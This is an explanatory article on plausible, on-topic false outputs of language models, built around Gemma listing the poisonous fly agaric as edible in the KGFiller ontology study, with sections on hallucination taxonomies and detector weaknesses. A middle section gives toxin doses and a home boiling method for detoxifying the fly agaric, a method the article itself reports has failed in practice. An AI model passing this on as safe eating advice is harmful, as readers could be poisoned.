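# On-topic false outputs of language models and why automatic checks miss them

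## A poisonous mushroom in a list of edible ones

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its replies are mostly fluent, but some are false. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations, a loose term that covers several kinds of failure. Some leave the subject, as when a request for cat breeds returns a cartoon character. An on-topic false output fits the request and has the right form, but is false. It is hard to notice because a correct answer would have the same form and subject.

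*Large language models as oracles for instantiating ontologies with domain-specific knowledge* (Ciatto, Agiollo and colleagues, 2024) describes KGFiller, a program that fills a structured store of facts by querying language models and saving the names it finds in their answers. In an experiment with food, Gemma, a small Google model, responded to a request for edible mushrooms with a list that began with *Amanita muscaria*, the fly agaric, a red mushroom with white spots that field guides generally class as poisonous. When the researchers asked about the species in a separate query, Gemma's answer was that it is poisonous.

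### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. The version of Gemma in the experiment has 7 billion of them. Before anyone puts a question to such a network, its developers run it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the weights step by step until the network predicts well how each passage continues. The trained network does one thing. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

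To answer a question, the software repeats that one operation. It feeds in the question, obtains the probabilities for the first word of the reply, picks a word, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text in again. A reply consisting of the words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ to a question q therefore has the probability

P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the network's estimate for one word, given everything before it.

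A setting called "temperature" controls how the software picks each word. At 0 it always takes the most probable word, so the same question yields the same reply. At 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so less likely words also turn up. Ciatto and colleagues left the setting at its default, which for Gemma was 0.1, close to deterministic. The name "fly agaric" therefore probably ranked high among the possible continuations, and an unlucky draw is a poor explanation for its place at the head of the list.

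No step in this loop looks anything up. The replies are still far from arbitrary, because people who write about mushrooms mostly write true things, and a network that predicts their text well will often produce true statements. KGFiller depends on this. Its authors hypothesize that training on the web gives a model a good deal of specialist knowledge in almost any field, and that suitable questions can draw it out. They treat the model as an "oracle" to consult instead of a pile of documents, but warn against trusting it blindly.

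### The food ontology

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed structure that programs can query. KGFiller fills ontologies, which are knowledge bases with formally defined classes, relations and rules that programs can use to draw inferences.

A class is a category, such as edible mushroom, and an instance is a thing that someone has placed in it, such as porcini. (Porcini is a kind of mushroom, not a single specimen, but a food ontology treats kinds of food as its individual items.) If edible mushroom is a subclass of edible thing, then every instance of edible mushroom is also an instance of edible thing, and a program can conclude that porcini is edible without anyone having stored that fact. A relation links two instances, and its definition specifies which class each must belong to. People usually write a single fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "carbonara,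 has ingredient, egg". Class membership can also be written as a triple, as in "porcini, is a, edible mushroom".

Engineers tend to build an ontology in two stages. They first define the classes and relations, which form an empty skeleton, and then populate it with instances and the links between them. Populating by hand takes specialists a long time. Most automatic methods before KGFiller extracted instances from a collection of documents, which somebody had to gather and which might cover the field badly. KGFiller needs only the skeleton, a set of question templates and access to a language model.

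The skeleton in the experiment has 54 classes. The top class is edible things, and all the others fall under it, including a class of recipes with subclasses for Italian, Chinese and other cuisines. A relation connects ingredients to the recipes that contain them. The skeleton started with no instances. The authors drew up the classes from common sense and note that a scientifically accurate nutritional ontology would have needed a nutritionist. In slides on the same work, Ciatto and colleagues describe the practical aim, which was to build a virtual coach that advises people on what to eat and when. Such a coach needs data on recipes and ingredients before it has any users, and the project did not have enough.

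### Four phases of questions

KGFiller begins with the *population phase*. It works through the classes from the most specific upwards, inserts each class's name into a template, and sends the result to the model. The template's four variants ask for either "instances" or "examples", with or without a request for names only. For the mushrooms, one variant would read roughly "examples list for class edible mushrooms, names only". The authors also gave the model the role of a dietician, to keep its replies to food. A parser extracts the names from the reply, and the program makes each one an instance of the class, which is how *Amanita muscaria* was added to the edible mushrooms.

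The *relation phase* adds the links. For carbonara, the program sends "ingredient list for carbonara, names only" and stores a link to each ingredient in the reply. If an ingredient is not yet in the ontology, the program adds it as an instance of whatever class the relation's definition allows. That class is often much too broad, since the definition only requires an ingredient to be edible.

The *redistribution phase* therefore moves instances into narrower classes. Suppose egg has been placed in the general class of edible things. The program prompts the language model for the "most adequate class for egg among:", followed by a list of that class's direct subclasses and the word "concise". If the reply contains one of them, egg moves down into it, and the program repeats the question one level lower. If not, egg stays where it is. An instance can move down the hierarchy, but it cannot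 leave a class in which it never belonged. A poisonous species among the edible mushrooms can only stay there or move into a narrower class of edible mushroom, if there is one.

The last phase, the *merging phase*, removes duplicates. Within each class, KGFiller finds pairs of names that share a run of more than four characters and asks the language model about each pair, "should instances A and B be merged together as semantic and ontologic duplicates?" It requests a yes or no answer and sets the temperature to 0 so that the answer does not depend on chance.

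The program asks the model for names, ingredients, the best subclass and duplicates, but never whether an entry is true. The merging phase comes closest, because it already asks yes-or-no questions about stored entries and reads the replies automatically. The same mechanism could have handled a query such as "is *Amanita muscaria* edible?" The authors considered asking the model several times and keeping only the suggestions that persisted, but objected that this would take many more queries and slow the process down.

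KGFiller guarantees only that every new instance and link conforms to the skeleton's definitions, and that every instance ends up in the most specific class available, as far as the model's replies can determine it. Ciatto and colleagues say they do not guarantee correctness, meaning the truth of the information. Their example is poisonous mushrooms in a class of edible ones. They expect experts to review the result and keep, adjust or discard its contents.

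### What the authors counted

The KGFiller experiments used eight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo are from OpenAI, and anyone can download the other six, which are Llama 2, OpenChat 3.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma, Mixtral and Nous Hermes. The method's low cost makes it attractive. The GPT-3.5 Turbo run made 1,236 queries in under 16 minutes and cost six cents. The Gemma run was free and took about five hours, largely because the free service limits how fast a user may send queries.

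The four authors scored the results by hand, because no reference answers existed and no simple program could mark the entries right or wrong without them. They had made up their own ontology partly so that no model could do well merely by having seen it in training. Each author judged every instance independently, and a majority vote settled disagreements. They do not report how often they disagreed or what they did when the vote was tied. All four are computer scientists, and a reader without special knowledge will spot meaningless text at once but may well miss an inedible mushroom with a proper Latin name, so the counts for errors of that sort are best read as a minimum.

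The errors fall into six types, five for instances and one for relations. The table gives the numbers for Gemma and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the fewest errors.

| Type of error | Meaning | Gemma | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced | The instance belongs in the ontology but sits in a wrong class, or in one that is too general | 70 | 37 |
| Incorrect | The name means something but has no place in the ontology, such as "Bolognese" (a person from Bologna) left over from "Bolognese sauce" | 2 | 1 |
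| Meaningless | The name makes no sense at all, often because the parser took part of a refusal for an answer | 21 | 0 |
| Class-like | The instance repeats its class, such as "meat" in the class of meats | 16 | 13 |
| Duplicate | Two instances mean the same thing, such as "apple" and "apples" | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong relation | The link is false, such as onions in carbonara | 290 of 989 links | 51 of 736 links |

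Gemma supplied 433 instances, of which 107 (24.7 per cent) had at least one error. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied 511, of which 44 (8.6 per cent) had errors. Only Mixtral had a higher error rate than Gemma, at 27.1 per cent. The five error types for Gemma add up to 112 rather than 107 because a single instance can have several errors. For three of the other models (GPT-4 Turbo, OpenChat and Nous Hermes), the types add up to slightly fewer errors than there are faulty instances, which cannot be right. The discrepancies are small, between one and eight, but they mean the last digit of these figures may be unreliable.

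To compare the models, Ciatto and colleagues condense the counts into one quality score,

Q = (TI − TE + TR − E_wr) / (TI + TR),

where TI is the number of instances, TE the number of instances with errors, TR the number of links and E_wr the number of wrong links. Q is simply the share of all entries in which the authors found no fault. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.924 and Gemma 0.721. An earlier method, Harvest, which also draws its facts from a language model without documents, scored between 0.17 and 0.26 on the same food skeleton. That comparison flatters KGFiller somewhat, because the authors ran Harvest with the models of its original publication, which have at most 355 million weights.

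These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages should not be read as error rates for current systems. The journal version, published under the same title in *Knowledge-Based Systems* (Ciatto, Agiollo and colleagues, 2025), contains the same figures and the same passage about the mushroom. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The nearest recent work is *CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark that tests nine language models on a related task, in which they write the skeleton itself from questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. The models recovered the vocabulary more reliably than the structure. The benchmark did not ask them to fill the classes with instances, so the results offer no evidence on whether a newer model would still put a poisonous species among the edible ones.

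### The worst kind of mistake

The authors counted errors and also ranked examples of them by how much they matter. They ranked small slips lowest, such as the wrong spices in a recipe, because recipes vary with taste and a reader can quickly find and fix the mistake. Next come entries that had no good place in the skeleton, such as a crocodile placed with the poultry. Hallucinations proper rank above these, such as a chemotherapy infusion in a class meant for drinks like tea.

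The fly agaric (*Amanita muscaria*) is at the top, under the heading "worrying hallucinations". The authors explain that a hallucination usually produces an entry that does not fit the context and should not be in the ontology at all, but a model can also produce a false statement that does fit. They call this probably "the worst possible scenario for the ontology construction process", because such statements are very hard to detect and can be dangerous. The fly agaric does not look out of place in a list of mushrooms, and a person who trusted the list could eat it.

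The ranking rests on the authors' judgement and a handful of examples. They remark that the ontologies from the two GPT models had the fewest worrying mistakes, but they publish no count of such mistakes for any model. Readers cannot work out a count from the six error types either, because the authors do not say under which type they counted the mushroom. It could be a misplaced instance, a real mushroom in a semantically wrong class. It would then be one of 70 such errors for Gemma, in a column that also includes harmless entries whose class was merely too broad. But the whole ontology lies under the class of edible things and has no correct place for a poisonous species, so the mushroom could instead be an incorrect instance, a meaningful name that does not belong. In that case it is one of only two such errors for Gemma.

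The quality score doesn't help either, because it gives every faulty instance the same weight. Gemma's ontology has 1,422 entries, counting both instances and links. Replacing the fly agaric with a chanterelle in the class of edible mushrooms would raise the score from 0.7208 to 0.7215, as much as correcting an instance of "meat" in the class of meats.

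## What makes an output on-topic, plausible and false

Counting errors like the fly agaric example requires a rule for recognising them, which the six error types in the KGFiller study do not provide. A workable rule is that the output must have the right form, fit the request and be false. An output can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

### Form, fit and falsity

Form is the simplest condition. If someone asks for names, any name has the right form, but an apology doesn't. An output can have the right form without making sense, so "Bolognese" passes as the name of a recipe.

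Fit needs more care. In one sense the fly agaric does not fit a request for edible mushrooms, because it isn't one. But if fit meant that, every false answer would be off-topic and there would be nothing left to define. The way out is to split the request. Someone who wants edible mushrooms wants things of a general kind (mushrooms) that also have a certain property (being edible). An answer fits if it is of the right kind, and it is true if it also has the property. Writing K for the kind and P for the property, an answer x in the right form is an on-topic false output when

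K(x) and not P(x),

and it is off-topic when K(x) fails. The same split works for relations. A request for the ingredients of carbonara has "foodstuff" as its kind and "goes into carbonara" as its property.

The split between kind and property is a choice, though. Someone could instead take edible things as the kind and being a mushroom as the property, which would make the fly agaric off-topic and a carrot the on-topic false output. Ciatto and colleagues choose the more natural split, since they count the fly agaric as within the context because it is a mushroom. Anyone counting such errors has to state which split they use first.

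A name on its own, such as "*Amanita muscaria*", is neither true nor false because it makes no claim. In a list of edible mushrooms, it becomes false because readers take it to mean that people can eat the mushroom.

Harm is not among the conditions. A wrong birth year and a poisonous mushroom can be errors of exactly the same kind.

### Plausible to whom

Definitions of hallucination often include the word "plausible". Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, for instance, describe it as the generation of plausible but nonfactual content. That leaves open who finds the content plausible. The word only has a definite meaning relative to a judge and to what that judge knows. If I stands for the judge's information, an output is plausible to that judge when

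Pr(output is true | I) > t,

where t is some threshold, say one half. The output and the facts can stay the same while I changes, and the verdict changes with it.

A reader may miss a false output because they lack one small piece of information. Rubel and Arora (2008) point out in *A Study of Cultural Bias in Field Guide Determinations of Mushroom Edibility* that the fly agaric, which the dwarfs dance around in Disney's *Snow White*, is among the easiest mushrooms to recognise. A person who would never eat that mushroom may still accept "*Amanita muscaria*" in a list of edible mushrooms, because the Latin name doesn't bring the picture to mind. A mycologist would find the entry absurd because they know which mushroom the name refers to.

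Experience does not always help, because it may be with the wrong things. In *Further Reflections on Amanita muscaria as an Edible Species*, Viess recounts a case from Tanzania, where the fly agaric had arrived by accident with pine plantations. Local people had gathered edible relatives of it for generations. They often took only the caps, and an old fly agaric cap that has lost its white warts looks much like the local edible species. Two women and a child fell ill. Finnish mycologists who were in the country told the doctors that the patients would recover, as patients did in Scandinavia, but one of the women died the next day. The gatherers and the mycologists both knew a great deal about mushrooms, and both reached a wrong conclusion that was plausible given what they knew.

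Plausibility depends on who is judging, so it is better to leave it out of the definition and report it separately, naming the judge. An entry that a mycologist finds implausible is still an on-topic false output. The four judges in the KGFiller study are a fair stand-in for the people who would use a diet coach, but a poor one for a mycologist.

### The food entries, sorted

Ciatto and colleagues discuss seven entries that are useful for testing the conditions. Four appeared in the experiments. The other three (the refusal, the dog and the onions) are examples they use to explain their error types, and they do not report them as outputs of any particular model.

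| Entry | Origin | Right form? | Fits the request? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of refusal, stored as a kind of milk | Illustration | No | No | Makes no claim about milk |
| Dog, as edible meat | Illustration | Yes | Depends on how wide the kind is | Depends on the meaning of "edible" |
| Chemotherapy infusion, as a drink | Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crocodile, as poultry | Nous Hermes | Yes | Yes, if the kind is meat | Yes |
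| Pizza, as an American recipe | Mixtral | Yes | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "American" |
| Onions, as an ingredient of carbonara | Illustration | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the usual recipe |
| *Amanita muscaria*, as an edible mushroom | Gemma | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "edible" |

The refusal is the clearest failure of form because it is not the name of a milk, although its statement that the model has no list of milks to draw on may well be true.

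"Chemotherapy infusion" has the form of a name and contains the right word. "Infusion" can mean either a drink made by steeping leaves or a liquid that runs into a vein. The entry is an infusion in the medical sense, but it fails because the class was about food.

Ciatto and colleagues list pizza, along with the chemotherapy infusion, as an ordinary hallucination, one rank below the fly agaric. Pizza belongs with the fly agaric in form, fit and falsity, since it is a recipe and the class called for a recipe. The difference is that pizza harms nobody. The ranking thus combines the kind of error with its consequences. The two are worth keeping apart, because a check that misses either pizza or the fly agaric will probably miss the other for the same reason.

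It is also less certain that pizza is false. The authors reject it because it comes from Italy, but New York and Chicago have long had their own styles, and if the class means "dishes that Americans commonly cook", pizza belongs in it. The onions are similarly doubtful. Most Italian cooks would call them wrong, but recipes vary, as the authors acknowledge for spices. They also concede that an evaluator's own view matters most for two error types, the incorrect instance and the wrong relation. The counts of wrong links therefore depend partly on four people's ideas of what goes into a dish.

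Some entries can't be judged true or false because the item itself is fuzzy. The paper's example is whether peanut butter is a butter. Better evidence would not settle that question, so someone has to decide what the class is for.

### Where the subject ends

An output can be more or less on-topic, and a model can move off topic in small steps. In *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023) built hierarchies of concepts by asking GPT-3.5 for the subcategories of a starting concept, then for the subcategories of those, and so on. The model went from drinks to water to river, and from trees to apple to iPad. River is a tolerable answer to a question about kinds of water, as iPad is to one about kinds of Apple, but neither belongs in a hierarchy of drinks or trees.

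Whether such an answer is on-topic depends on whether it is judged against the latest question or the one that started the chain. Funk and colleagues attribute most of this drift to names that are too short. "Apple" is clear under "tree", but on its own it could mean a company. They repeated the starting and parent concepts, with short descriptions, in each later prompt and had the model confirm that each new item belonged under the starting concept. These changes removed most of the drift, but not false answers that stayed on the subject, such as fungi as a subcategory of non-flowering plants.

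*HALO*, an ontology of hallucination types (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2023), includes a narrower miss. A user asks about breakfast, and the model recommends good food for dinner. The answer is on-topic if the kind is food but off-topic if the kind is breakfast food, though the advice may still be sound. If the model had recommended the same dishes *for breakfast*, the answer would have fitted the request, and only the quality of the advice would be in question.

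Vague words make it hard to judge whether an output is false, as well as whether it fits. GPT-3.5 accepted healthcare facilities as a kind of commercial building and hospitals as a kind of healthcare facility, but it rejected hospitals as a kind of commercial building. These three answers cannot all be right if "is a kind of" is transitive, as it is in an ontology. Funk and colleagues consider the possibility that the first answer is wrong. They find it more interesting that each answer may be reasonable from an American point of view, with ordinary language too loose to support the inference from the first two answers to a third.

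Another example is the pair of statements "coffee is a hot drink" and "iced coffee is a kind of coffee". The first is fine in conversation, where people allow for exceptions. In an ontology, it is a rule about every coffee, so it implies that iced coffee is hot. A statement can therefore be acceptable when a model writes it but false once a program stores it as a rule.

### How the established categories overlap

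Researchers already sort hallucinations in several ways, and none of them picks out exactly the errors that are on-topic and false.

The word "hallucination" has an older use in machine translation, where it refers to fluent output that is unrelated to the source sentence. For example, a German sentence about train times might be translated into English as a remark about the weather. Such a translation is off-topic, and anyone who can read both languages will notice.

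The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from work on summaries and similar tasks. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model received. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of it says the regulator rejected the vaccine. That summary is also an on-topic false output, because it reads like a summary and concerns the vaccine but is wrong.

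The meaning of "extrinsic" is less settled. Huang and colleagues use it for output that nobody can verify from either the source text or outside knowledge, such as an invented remark by an unnamed official in a summary of the same article. Cossio uses it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Gemma's mushroom entry is not intrinsic, because Gemma had no source text to contradict. It is extrinsic by Cossio's definition but not by Huang and colleagues', because plentiful outside knowledge about the fly agaric contradicts it.

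For general-purpose models, Huang and colleagues prefer to distinguish factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be confirmed, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error is an output that departs from the instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, which is true but does not follow the instruction.

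The mushroom example is a factuality error, as are most on-topic false outputs, but the two categories only partly overlap. A false statement about something nobody asked about is a factuality error but is not on-topic, and some faithfulness errors are on-topic and false. Huang and colleagues describe a model that tries to solve 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8, and concludes that x = 3. They class this as a faithfulness error because the last step contradicts the one before it. The output is also on-topic and false, because it gives a value for x, as the user wanted, but the value is wrong. This error is unusually easy to catch because the evidence against it is one line above.

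Some researchers use "confabulation" only for false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model gives a different answer when asked again. For example, a model might say that an obscure botanist was born in 1871, then in 1884, then in 1869. At least two of these answers are on-topic and false. On-topic false outputs also include errors that the model repeats every time.

Models also repeat common mistakes. Huang and colleagues mention the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, when he actually improved on earlier designs. Many people believe this claim and have written it down, so a model trained on their text almost certainly encountered it. The claim is also on-topic and false, and it is plausible to nearly everyone. Gemma's fly agaric entry, by contrast, went against the common view.

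### A true answer to the wrong question

A model can also make the reverse error, replacing a false statement in its source with a true one when the user wanted the source as it stood. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. Asked to summarize the essay, a model describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. A teacher who marked the essay from that summary would miss the student's mistake.

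To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and put false names into them in two ways. In one, GPT-4o chose a replacement of the same type, a person for a person or a place for a place. The other was numerical. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that related words have similar vectors. The researchers took the vector v of a name, added random noise,

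v′ = v + α · δ, with δ drawn from a normal distribution,

and substituted the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the direction of v′. With a small α, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". They then had eight models summarise the altered texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them, and counted a correction whenever the original name came back and the false one disappeared.

In summaries of the texts with noise-based changes, GPT-4o corrected a little over 5 per cent of the altered names, and GPT-4o-mini about half as many. Llama models showed the same pattern, with the 8-billion-weight version correcting names at roughly twice the rate of the 1-billion one. This makes sense if correcting a name depends on having learned the right one. The rate varied more with the name's position in the text than with model size. GPT-4o corrected 11.8 per cent of the altered names in the first quarter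 of a text, 2.4 per cent in the middle half and 1.0 per cent in the last quarter. Li and colleagues note that Wikipedia articles tend to put the important facts first, so it is hard to tell whether position or importance is responsible. Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text cut their rates by about half. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the trend with size gives no reason to expect that the problem went away by itself.

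The case shows that the definition must specify what an output is false about. "Confucius was a Chinese philosopher" is true about Confucius but false as a report of what the student wrote, and as such a report it is an on-topic false output. The same sentence would be correct in a knowledge base that records facts and wrong in one that records what documents claim.

### Whether the fly agaric is edible

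Some people do eat the mushroom used so far as an example of a false entry, so the example is less clear-cut than KGFiller assumes.

The fly agaric contains two important toxins, ibotenic acid and the more potent muscimol. They intoxicate and can cause hallucinations, seizures and coma. Both dissolve in water. According to Rubel and Arora, boiling the mushroom and throwing the water away removes them and leaves good food. They cite the French physician Félix Archimède Pouchet, who in the 1830s boiled five caps per litre of water for 15 minutes. Dogs that drank the broth died, while dogs that ate the boiled caps thrived. Better evidence comes from the Japanese town of Sanada, where people boil the mushrooms and store them in salt. A study there in 2000 found neither toxin at detectable levels after this treatment. Some people in Sanada also grill or dry the caps, which has the opposite effect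 because it turns part of the ibotenic acid into muscimol.

Rubel and Arora also argue that field guides call the fly agaric poisonous out of cultural habit. Their main evidence is that guides are inconsistent. Cassava contains a cyanide compound, pokeweed shoots need three changes of boiling water, and taro burns the throat unless cooked properly, yet plant guides list all three as edible and explain how to prepare them. Mushroom guides also list morels and honey mushrooms as edible, though both are toxic raw. The label "poisonous" covers species that kill, upset the stomach or intoxicate. Rubel and Arora would like guides to list the fly agaric as edible, on condition that the cook slices it thinly, boils it for 15 minutes in plenty of salted water and discards the water.

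The inconsistency is real, but the cultural explanation for it is weaker. Rubel and Arora attribute much of it to English speakers' dislike of wild mushrooms and of boiling them. But they also looked briefly at guides from Russia, Italy and Japan, where people are fond of wild mushrooms, and found the same label with no mention of boiling.

Viess, a mushroom educator who helps identify specimens in poisoning cases, wrote a reply that draws on toxicologists and emergency doctors. She accepts that the toxins dissolve in water and that guide authors have their biases, but she rejects the step from "some people can make it safe" to "edible". One cap can hold a toxic dose for an adult, about 6 milligrams of muscimol or 60 of ibotenic acid, and spring and summer mushrooms may contain up to ten times as much as autumn ones. Rubel and Arora had found no adult death in North America that was indisputably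 due to the species. Viess points to a case in the US poison centres' data for 2004, in which a young man ate between six and ten freeze-dried caps and died after a cardiac arrest. She also describes two people who fell into comas after eating the mushroom. One froze to death while camping, and the other choked on vomit.

These deaths do not refute the claim about boiling, since nothing suggests that any of the victims had boiled the mushrooms and discarded the water. Her reports of failed preparation are more relevant. She knows of at least four people who had bad experiences after trying to detoxify the mushroom at home, and of a couple who forgot to throw the water away and became seriously intoxicated. Even Rubel and Arora's published recipe initially gave 4 ounces of mushroom as 250 grams, more than double the correct amount. The reported cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often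 the method fails, but they do show that a mushroom with a safe preparation method can still harm people who prepare it incorrectly.

The disagreement is about which single word to print next to the picture, and hardly at all about the chemistry. The toxicologist Michael Beug, whom Viess quotes, calls the species delicious but poisonous unless the cook boils it and discards the water, and he does not recommend eating it. Rubel and Arora could accept all of this except his advice.

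There is no such dispute about the death cap, a close relative. Both sides agree that its toxins, the amatoxins, survive boiling and every other way of cooking, so a model that listed it as edible would be wrong under any definition of the word.

### What "edible" has to specify

A class called "edible mushroom" could mean several things, and they sort the same species differently.

| Meaning of "edible" | Morel | Fly agaric | Death cap |
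|---|---|---|---|
| Safe raw | No | No | No |
| Safe after thorough ordinary cooking | Yes | No | No |
| Safe after some known treatment | Yes | Yes, after boiling in plenty of water that the cook discards | No |
| Customary food somewhere | Yes | Yes | No |

The preparation is the most important thing to state, and "cooked" is too vague. Rubel and Arora found two scientists, otherwise well disposed towards the species, who had written that cooking does little to reduce its toxicity. That claim is true of heat alone, but boiling water draws the toxins out.

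Safety also depends on the portion and on who is eating. Rubel and Arora cite a figure of more than a hundred deaths a year from nuts in the United States, but nuts still count as edible because most people can eat them without harm. The definition should also include a threshold for harm, since a food that causes a mild stomach ache should not get the same label as one that causes liver failure.

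"Edible" and "eaten" are also different properties. The first global assessment by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, counts 2,166 wild species of fungi as edible but could identify only 1,069 that people use as food. An ontology based on one list would mark many entries as false that the other would accept. Sources also conflict about individual species, so somebody has to decide what evidence is good enough. *New system for evidence-based mushroom classification* (2021) describes a proposed standard method for assessing edibility. Its developers hope the method will resolve such conflicts and guide the preparation of species that require it.

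The KGFiller skeleton specified none of this, but its purpose suggests a reading. For a virtual coach that tells ordinary people what to eat, "edible" has to mean something like "safe for most adults, in a normal portion, after ordinary cooking", and on that reading Gemma's entry is false. It could be true that the fly agaric is edible if the cook boils it and throws away the water, but the skeleton had no place to store that condition because its only relation linked ingredients to recipes.

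## How learned associations produce false answers

A language model usually gets well-known facts right, even though generating a reply doesn't involve looking anything up. The facts come from associations stored in its weights. Researchers have traced part of the process that turns these associations into answers, and the same process can produce false answers.

### How a model recalls a fact

The network works through a text in layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each word, and the layer adds to it:

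new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update.

The attention update brings in information from earlier words. The feed-forward update uses only the word's own vector and seems to add much of the stored knowledge. After the top layer, the network turns the last word's vector into probabilities for the next word.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, use three steps to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

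1. The network builds a representation of the subject. In the early layers, feed-forward updates load the vector of the subject's last word with related material. When the researchers converted the vector for "Iron Man" back into words, the top ones included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Attention carries information to the last word of the sentence, where the prediction happens. It comes from the words for the relation ("is owned by") and then, in higher layers, from the subject.
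3. Attention units in the upper layers read off an attribute of the subject that suits the relation.

The evidence for the second step is that the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60 per cent when the researchers stopped information passing from the subject to the last word in the middle and upper layers.

Geva and colleagues studied only sentences that the models completed correctly, but none of the three steps tests whether the attribute is true of the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name appears very often alongside Chicago. That association leads to the right completion for "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", but it can also lead to "Chicago" for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the answer is Honolulu. The representation of Obama contains both cities,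 and if "born" has too little influence on the last step, the model outputs the city with the stronger association.

The paper's example of a true completion, that Obama *studied* in Chicago, is false. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so people seem able to make this mistake too.

### Separating two kinds of false answer

To find out how often false answers arise this way, Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata, a public knowledge base, to build 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They chose these topics because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess from the person's name. They did not include birthplaces, so the Obama case illustrates the problem but is not one of their results. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". A program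 compared the answers with Wikidata, and another language model judged those that did not match outright.

The researchers then ran each question again with attention from the person's name blocked, and measured how far the probabilities for the next word shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q the one after blocking and M the average of the two, it is

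JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The shift is zero when blocking changes nothing, and it is larger the more the two distributions differ. A large shift means the answer depended heavily on the person's name.

A false answer counted as an *associated hallucination* if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
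|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16 per cent of LLaMA's false answers and 14 per cent of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict threshold, the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must also fall below that average, so "unassociated" does not mean that the name had no influence.

The mix of answers changes with how well known the person is. The researchers sorted people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough stand-in for how often they appear in training text. In the least-viewed group, 5 per cent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated hallucinations and 94 per cent were unassociated hallucinations. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. Associated hallucinations are mainly errors about famous subjects, but even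 in the most-viewed group they made up less than a third of the false answers.

The labels came from blocking attention, so attention from the name unsurprisingly mattered more for associated hallucinations. Other measurements depend less on how the labels were assigned. In LLaMA's middle layers, the vectors for the names were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5 per cent shorter for unassociated hallucinations. At the last word, the vectors for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while those for associated hallucinations were mixed with those for correct answers.

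### Why detectors miss the associated errors

Many proposed detectors look for signs of error in the model's internal vectors or in the probability it gives its answer. The usual way to score them is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every answer a suspicion score s, and the AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random false answer above a random correct one:

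AUROC = Pr(s(false answer) > s(correct answer)), with ties counting one half.

A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Given 100 pairs of one true and one false answer, the detector, with its score of 0.69, picks out the false answer in 69 of them.

Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors. Three were small classifiers that they trained on the models' internal signals, and the other two used answer probability and page views. Each test set contained 200 correct answers and 200 false ones of a single kind.

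| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector of the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

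(The Mistral figures for the name vector and page views are up to 0.08 higher or lower in the paper's appendix, but the pattern is the same.) Detection by repeated sampling had the same weakness.

The paper concludes that the internal signals show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The page-view result supports this conclusion, since page views contain no information about the answer but separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers nearly as well as the internal signals do. A detector could therefore score around 0.9 just by distinguishing obscure people from famous ones.

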